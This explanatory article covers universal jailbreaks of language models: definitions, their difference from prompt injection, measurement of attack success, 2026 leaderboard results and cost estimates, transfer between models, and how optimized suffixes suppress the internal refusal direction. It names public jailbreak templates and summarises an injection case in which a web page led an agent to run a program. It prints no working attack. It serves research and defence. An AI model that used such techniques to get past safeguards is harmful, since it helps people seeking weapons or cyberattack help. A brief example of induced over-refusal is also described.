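# Universal jailbreaks of language models, and defenses by retraining and prompt rewriting

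## What a universal jailbreak is

A universal jailbreak is a reusable piece of text that makes a large language model answer many requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some universal jailbreaks are short strings that mean nothing to a human reader, while others are long, readable templates with a slot for the request. Developers worry about them most in areas where a model's help could contribute to mass harm, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

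### How a chat model reads a request

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply of H tokens as a product of these single steps:

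$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. Each new token depends on everything before it, so any text in the input, even text unrelated to the question, can change the probability of a refusal.

Before the user's message reaches the model, the chat software puts it into a chat template, a fixed layout with labels for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turn and the start of the assistant's reply. In the simplest case, the user controls only the words in the user's turn. Current products often send the model much more text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also counts earlier conversation turns, tool descriptions and tool outputs among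 the parts of the input that an attacker might manipulate.

The model receives all of this as one long sequence. Training teaches it to treat text differently depending on the label above it, but it doesn't always do so. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models infer where a passage came from partly from its writing style. When the researchers reworded hostile passages in a plainer style without changing their meaning, the average attack success rate in their data (the share of attempts that worked) fell from 61% to 10%.

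### Refusal training and filters

A language model is first trained on huge amounts of text, some of it objectionable, and will then continue more or less any text. Developers therefore add safety training, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it will probably refuse harmful requests but still answer ordinary ones normally. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives requests about producing biological or chemical weapons as its example of harmful requests.

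Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anthropic's researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which the company has trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, and these answer questions that the public version refuses. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the internal activations, called the refusal direction. A jailbreak therefore only has to make the model more likely to answer than to refuse.

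Because training alone let some jailbreaks through, several companies now put separate filters, called safeguard classifiers, around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier reads what the user sends and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier makes a new prediction at every token and can stop the answer partway. A text that suppresses refusal in the main model still has to get past both classifiers. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out from the classifiers' training, the guarded system refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

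Filters use computing time and produce false refusals, which block harmless requests. Anthropic accepts some false refusals on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. This includes inputs that defeat only the model's filters.

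People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes the two in a blog post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on top of a model, and works because the application joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

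A prompt injection typically arrives in something the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, such as a document, an email or the output of a tool. Willison gives the example of security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose web page got an early Claude agent to download and launch a program. The agent's user had asked for nothing harmful and was the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the target is the developer's policy on what the model may help with.

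The two can overlap. An attacker might plant a jailbreak in a web page, and Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool output as more authoritative than the user's words. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A model that refuses every request for weapons advice could still follow an instruction in a web page to forward a user's private email, since forwarding email is not forbidden in itself.

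### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" can refer to requests, to models or to defenses, and writers do not always say which they mean.

"Universal jailbreak" now usually means one that works across many requests. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, uses a somewhat weaker definition, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a "reusable key" and sets the threshold at three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

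The restriction to one domain matters because companies defend some subjects much harder than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Xander Davies said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A jailbreak that is universal for the lightly defended subjects may fail on biology.

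A jailbreak made for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is separate from universality, because a text can make one model comply with every request and have no effect on another model. Transfer seems to depend on the medium. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that text jailbreaks transfer between language models, while two independent studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models.

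*Across defenses.* A jailbreak that works on a model may fail once the provider adds filters. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". This claim does not imply that any single text produced by the technique defeats every defense.

The same caution applies to the institute's statement that it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, which does not mean that the same jailbreak worked on all of them. Its report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one, while the other took more than seven hours and a newly developed jailbreak.

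### From image perturbations to chat models

The idea is older than chatbots. By the mid-2010s researchers knew that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to people, could make an image classifier mislabel it, but they computed a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper usually dated to its 2017 conference publication, asked whether one change could serve for nearly all pictures. If *k̂*(*x*) is the label that a classifier gives to image *x*, they wanted a single perturbation *v* that satisfies

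$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\ne\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The condition on the left keeps the change small, and the one on the right requires it to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images. Definitions of a universal jailbreak are similar, with requests in place of images and a harmful, useful answer in place of a wrong label. FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold corresponds to δ = 0.25. These definitions drop the limit on size, since nobody requires a jailbreak to be short or hard to notice.

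The study found such perturbations for all six networks it tested. On 50,000 images not used to compute them, they changed between 78% and 94% of the labels. They also worked on other networks, though less well. A perturbation computed for one of the six changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. The paper calls these perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks.

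Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested retraining as a defense. They trained one network further on images altered with a pool of ten different perturbations, then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their triggers were short sequences of tokens that pushed a model toward a chosen output regardless of the text they were added to. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word could cut accuracy on the "follows" cases from about 90% to under 1%. A model that had not been used to make the triggers did just as badly. The researchers traced part of the effect to shortcuts that the models had learned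 from biases in the training data. This may help explain why one short text can work on so many inputs, because the model applies the same shortcuts to all of them.

Wallace and colleagues also explained why universality makes an attack more dangerous. An attacker can use a trigger without access to the target model's internals, and whoever finds one can share it with anyone. Their triggers were not jailbreaks, however, because the models of 2019 had no refusal training to defeat. One trigger made GPT-2 produce racist text, but GPT-2 was only continuing the text it was given.

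Developers later trained models to refuse harmful requests, which gave attackers a safeguard to break. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that adding one optimized suffix to many different harmful requests could make chat models from several companies comply, though success varied widely between models.

Most of the changes since then have been to the systems around the models. Providers patch the exact jailbreak texts that circulate in public, as Timm and colleagues point out, and classifiers now protect the best-defended models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports that the company's first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them and many for the other two.

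It is unclear whether anyone has solved the underlying problem. In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attack from the 2023 paper, and pointed to the classifiers as the relevant work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the same month, Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance and expects that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Filters also depend on the provider running the model. Users can switch them off in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

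### Why the term now mostly means templates

The universal jailbreaks in the 2023 paper were meaningless strings. In reports from 2025 and 2026, the term usually refers to readable templates. Sharma and colleagues give two publicly circulated prompts, "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode", as examples. Their definition uses the word "approach", which allows the wording to vary.

Patching probably explains much of the shift. A fixed string is easy to recognize once it is public, but a template can be reworded without losing what made it work. Timm and colleagues assumed this when they built their tests, taking mechanisms from published jailbreaks and writing new versions. Their first edition also deliberately leaves out methods that search for a prompt by repeatedly querying the target, so its results describe prepared, reusable attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language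 Models* (2026) uses "universal jailbreak" more broadly, for any reusable "master key", including images and audio.

The other reason concerns the harms that companies fear most. Producing a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives such a person serious help only if its answers are detailed enough to act on, cover the great majority of the questions that come up, and are reliable, because a novice cannot check them. Davies makes a similar point more casually, contrasting a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" for consistently getting harmful, accurate information.

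Rough arithmetic shows how much coverage matters. Suppose a project needs twenty answers and a jailbreak obtains each one independently. If it works half the time, the chance of getting all twenty at the first attempt is about one in a million. If it works 95% of the time, the chance is about 36%. These figures don't estimate actual success rates, because attackers can try again and failures probably cluster on the best-guarded questions. But retries take time and leave records, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of customer data on Fable 5 partly to study and respond to jailbreaks.

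The argument from many steps is weaker for cyberattacks, where one answer can sometimes be enough. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks on four criteria: how broad the jailbreak is, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A broad jailbreak is rated at the bottom of the scale if it adds nothing to existing tools, while a narrow one can be rated higher if a single output is dangerous enough. Anthropic's example of such an output is a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

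## How universality is measured and how current models score

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, researchers add it to each harmful request in a list and count how many of the model's answers are both harmful and useful. The share of requests on which it works is its attack success rate. This rate depends on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets, and both vary widely between research teams.

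### Attack success rate

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common definition as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t\le K:\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

Here *q*ᵢ is one of *n* requests, *y*ᵢₜ is the model's answer to it on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The result is the share of requests for which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, so more attempts can raise it but not lower it.

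The formula doesn't require the same text to work each time. If ten jailbreaks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, an attacker who tries all ten has a 100% success rate, even though none of the ten is universal. To measure universality, a tester has to run one fixed text on a whole domain and compare that text's success rate with a threshold. Several attack methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested produce a new text for every request, so a high score for one of these methods is not evidence of a universal jailbreak.

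### Judges

A judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests throughout, and scored the answers in three ways. The simplest was keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Another was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed a published set of scoring instructions called StrongREJECT. This judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if it is, 0 if not), rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is from 1 to 5, and combines the three:

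$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0, and an answer counts as a success if *z* is above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5 and fails.

One of the eight attacks ranked first under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request in English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they provide no help.

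A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, found no successes for an attack that the Qwen3 judge scored at 37.3%, so the Qwen3 judge is not simply stricter. Without human labels for the same answers, nobody can tell which judge was wrong. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which model judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests. A success rate from a model judge means little until someone has compared the judge with people on the kind of answers it will score.

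### Why a single answer misleads

Chat software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues note that if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack has not improved.

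They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, neither keyword matching nor the Qwen3 judge found a success. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching found a success for 100% of requests and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. Some of those answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless answers. The 50% figure may therefore be too high, but testing only one answer per request clearly understated the risk.

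Testers may not need huge samples to correct for this. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in observed success came when the number of answers per prompt went from small to moderate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, because of such differences, comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A rate of 90% after a hundred tries with a keyword judge and a rate of 30% after one try with a strict judge could describe equally well-defended models. Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs the same texts on several models and scores all the answers the same way.

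### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested four leading models in June and July 2026: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half of the requests ask for technical information that is dangerous regardless of why someone wants it, and half openly state a harmful aim. The team used a jailbroken open-weight model to draft many of the requests, and outside experts reviewed the technical half. Under FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold, a universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain.

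The team built 1,500 jailbreaks, which it calls variants, from 67 building blocks taken mostly from public sources. Software combined the blocks at random for 1,000 variants. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, chose the combinations for the other 500.

Running every variant on every request and every model would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team worked in stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They ran the variants that were left on all 72 requests. The first screen keeps most good jailbreaks and discards most weak ones. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% would pass about 6% of the time.

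Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer. One rated how fully the answer complied, another rated its relevance to the request, and the third checked how much of a list of expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. To check the judges, team members labeled 600 answers by hand and reviewed every disagreement. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the answers that were not real jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

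Because of that miss rate, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the number FAR.AI counted. If the judges missed the same share of successes for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where they missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. The miss rate must have varied between jailbreaks, though, because ten expert-guided jailbreaks passed the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3.

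The table gives the results from Timm and colleagues. It includes every variant that was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert-guided variants | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
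| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The experienced red-teamer's variants were universal far more often than the random ones. The rates were 77% and 6.3% on Grok 4.5, and 46% and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer had not tuned the variants to any particular model.

Biology was the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Filtering is one likely reason, since all four providers' systems blocked at least 80% of direct biology requests before the model began to answer. In the other domains, Gemini's system blocked almost no direct requests at that stage. The leaderboard therefore scores the whole product, including its filters, and can't show how well the underlying model would do alone. Fable 5's system blocked every direct request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked hardly any direct chemical requests, yet no jailbreak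 was universal for it in that domain either, so some other layer must have stopped the attempts.

The judges seem unlikely to have missed successful jailbreaks of Claude and GPT. The human labelers read 200 answers that the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave to jailbreak attempts and, after review, found no real successes.

The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none. So almost all of the successes in the table were due to the jailbreaks.

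Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said nobody should read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. This caveat is fair, and it also applies to the models that scored zero, because the test left out attacks that adapt to their target.

### From counts to dollars

Of the 1,000 variants tried against Grok 4.5, 63 were universal jailbreaks, so an attacker who draws variants at random from the same pool will find one about once in every 16 tries and has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 46 tries. FAR.AI calculated its $58 figure by dividing its search cost by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650, or $3.65 per variant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives one success in every 56 variants and about $5 per variant.

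This division is impossible when the count is zero, but a count of zero still puts an upper limit on the share of variants that are universal. If a share *p* of all variants in the pool were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so with 95% confidence the true share is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

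An upper bound of 0.3% still leaves room for many universal jailbreaks. The pool contains more than 100 million possible combinations, so the test is consistent with 300,000 of them being universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, or with none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for rare events in general, including where more data would provide the missing evidence and where it would not.

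To get a dollar figure from a zero, Timm and colleagues use a model of a thrifty attacker. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

The average price of one query is *c̄*, and the bracket gives the expected number of queries per variant. The attacker screens each variant with *K*₁ = 8 queries. A share *s̄* of variants pass, and the attacker continues testing those up to a total of *K* = 103 queries each, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. *N* is the number of variants, and *w*ᵥ is the estimated probability that variant *v* passes both the screen and the full test. The fraction is therefore the number of variants the attacker expects to try. The factor *R* raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because it is harder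 to find one of ten copies of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas.

When nothing works, the sum in the denominator approaches zero and the cost approaches infinity. The team then replaces the sum with −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which is the "three" in the rule of three. With 1,000 variants, the fraction becomes 333 and the resulting bound is about $14,200.

The $58 and $14,200 figures thus come from different calculations, so comparing them directly exaggerates the gap. Under the thrifty-attacker formula, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. The strongest models are at least 24 to 139 times as expensive to break as these two, rather than about 240 times as expensive as Grok 4.5. The models rank in the same order under every setting the team tried.

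The order of the domains is less consistent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at a price of $24, but under the formula cyber is the most expensive of the model's four breakable domains. The post also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. In the report, a jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and random search against Grok 4.5 found no universal jailbreak in biology.

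These figures exclude the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's toolkit, which they assume the attacker already has. The bound of $14,200 applies only to a random search of this pool, and it is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures difficulty in hours of expert work, as Davies describes.

A price doesn't show how much harm the answers could do, either. FAR.AI's judges checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a grading system in November 2026 that weighs capability gain as well as breadth and ease of use, as Anthropic's draft scale does. FAR.AI's counts measure breadth and its prices roughly indicate ease of use, but they provide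 little information about capability gain.

### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models. The results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* date from July 2026, and OpenAI and Google released newer models in November.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers some of these models, but its misuse scores measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, not universality. For chemical weapons, the score is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 of them would break the chemical weapons safeguards at least once about half the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. But each break is one harmful answer, and the text that produced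 it may fail on every other request. A model could also have a low score per attempt and still have a universal jailbreak that few attackers have found.

FAR.AI has also tested newer open-weight models one at a time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this Chinese model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and on up to 99.4% with one short text, reused unchanged. The text was therefore nearly universal across requests, but the result is not evidence that it transfers to other models, because it concerns only one.

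### Does a jailbreak carry over to other models?

The clearest recent case of transfer involves two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. Someone had already published one of the three on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it succeeded on every request to V4-Pro with its wording unchanged.

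This shows that a jailbreak can still work after a change of model, at least when the maker hasn't fixed the weakness. One text tested on one pair of models from the same company can't show how often that happens. DeepSeek has since paid for an outside test of a later version. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the company could not revise or veto the findings. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the later version's safeguards can still be bypassed.

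In a broader test, also from 2026, an independent researcher ran a single template on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher counted an answer as a success only if a model judge gave it a perfect score. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. It succeeded on all 179 requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and on none to three newer Anthropic models. A biologist who read some of the answers from Gemini and Grok models found extensive, usable detail, although parts were incomplete or scientifically wrong.

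In this test, whether the template counted as universal for Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on the domain and the reasoning setting. With extended reasoning turned down, the model complied with 34% of all the requests but with 26 of the 29 about cyberattacks. By FAR.AI's threshold, that makes the template universal for the model in the cyber domain, though it falls far short overall. With reasoning turned up, the template succeeded on 19 of the 29, which is below the threshold. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help on only one of the 179 requests, but FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for it, so resistance to one famous or powerful jailbreak is poor evidence of resistance to others.

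Older research suggests the opposite. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy studied short optimized strings of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They found that transfer among 13 open models was "poor and inconsistent". The study first appeared in 2024 under the title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

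Transfer depended heavily on how developers had trained the models. Strings transferred to several models whose safety training consisted of imitating example answers, but not to models trained by preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings made for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. When the researchers optimized three strings on both versions at once, two of them got no harmful answers from either model on a standard set of requests.

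Meade and colleagues tested how reliably one search method produces transferable strings, and found that it does so not very reliably. They do not claim that no such strings exist. Whether any jailbreak transfers is a separate question, which a single success can settle. The template in the 23-model test was far from typical, since its author had refined it over several days and checked it on several leading models before the full test. Most strings may well transfer badly while the best templates transfer widely.

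Estimating how often jailbreaks transfer between models requires a set that wasn't selected for success. The random variants come closest, because FAR.AI ran the same 1,000 on all four models. Of these, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at most 18 of the 63 (29%) were also universal on Gemini. The expert-guided variants overlapped more. Of those 500, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 1,500 variants was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

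## How a short string suppresses refusal inside a model

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 mean nothing to a reader, so they can't work by offering the model an argument or a role to play. Researchers have looked for their effect in the model's internal computations. The best-supported account, which comes from small open-weight models, is that the string takes over the model's attention just before the answer begins, which weakens an internal signal that would normally lead to a refusal.

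### Activations and attention

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through the model's layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call these vectors activations and the running total at each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to compute the probabilities for the next token.

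Part of what a layer adds comes from processing each token separately. The rest comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head adds to token *i* a weighted sum of vectors *u*ⱼ computed from the tokens up to and including *i*:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=1$$

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. If a head gives 80% of its weight to a harmful request and an added suffix then receives 70%, at most 30% is left for the request.

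The attention sum at each token never includes later tokens, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the activations of the request's own tokens. It can affect only what follows it, starting with the few chat-template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the refusal signal at exactly these template tokens. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. For layer *l* and template token *i*, the result is

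$$\mathbf r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where **x** is the activation for prompt *t*. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each instruction and leaves what distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones in general. The calculation gives one candidate vector for every layer and template token. The team kept the candidate that had the most control over refusal and otherwise changed the model's behavior little.

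A difference between two averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than its cause, so the team also intervened on it in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction from a model's activations, the model refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction, models refused harmless requests too. With it added, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that the information could be dangerous.

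These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

They then examined one jailbreak string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the jailbreak string, and with a random string of the same length, to check whether any added nonsense would have the same effect. At the last token before the answer, the activations had a large component along the refusal direction both when the request stood alone and when it came with the random string. With the jailbreak string, this component fell to about the level of harmless requests.

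The team traced part of the drop to attention. They examined the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally put much of their attention on the request, but when the jailbreak string was added, that attention shifted to the string and the heads contributed much less to the refusal direction. This part of the study was preliminary, since it covered only one string.

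### How far a string pushes

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. For each of four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 strings per model. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 pairs of a string and a request per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

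For each pair, the team compared the activation without the string, **a**, with the activation after adding it, **a**′, both at the end of the instruction. If **r** is the refusal direction, the suffix push is

$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=\langle \mathbf a,\mathbf r\rangle-\langle \mathbf a',\mathbf r\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far an activation extends along **r**. A positive push means that the string moved the activation away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the size of the movement in all other directions:

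$$\delta^{\perp}=\big\|(\mathbf a'-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf r}\,\mathbf a')-(\mathbf a-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf r}\,\mathbf a)\big\|$$

Here proj means the part of the activation that lies along **r**. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the refusal direction **r** is (1, 0) and a string moves the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3). The first coordinate falls by 3, which is the push, and the second rises by 2, which is the orthogonal shift.

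The third quantity, refusal connectivity, is the starting value ⟨**a**, **r**⟩, or 4 in the example. It measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a string.

The team used logistic regression to relate all three quantities to success. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

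| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Push has a large positive coefficient for every model, and it is the largest of the three for all but Vicuna. On Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3% when all three quantities are at their averages, and increasing push by one standard deviation raises it to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from about 0.14% to 0.41%. The three quantities together also explain much less of the variation on that model, so other factors must decide most of the outcomes.

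The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When the team tested it alone, a larger shift correlated with more success on all four models. In the joint regression, its effect is small and changes sign from model to model. A likely reason is that strings that move the activation far tend to move it in every direction at once, so the shift, taken alone, partly reflects the push.

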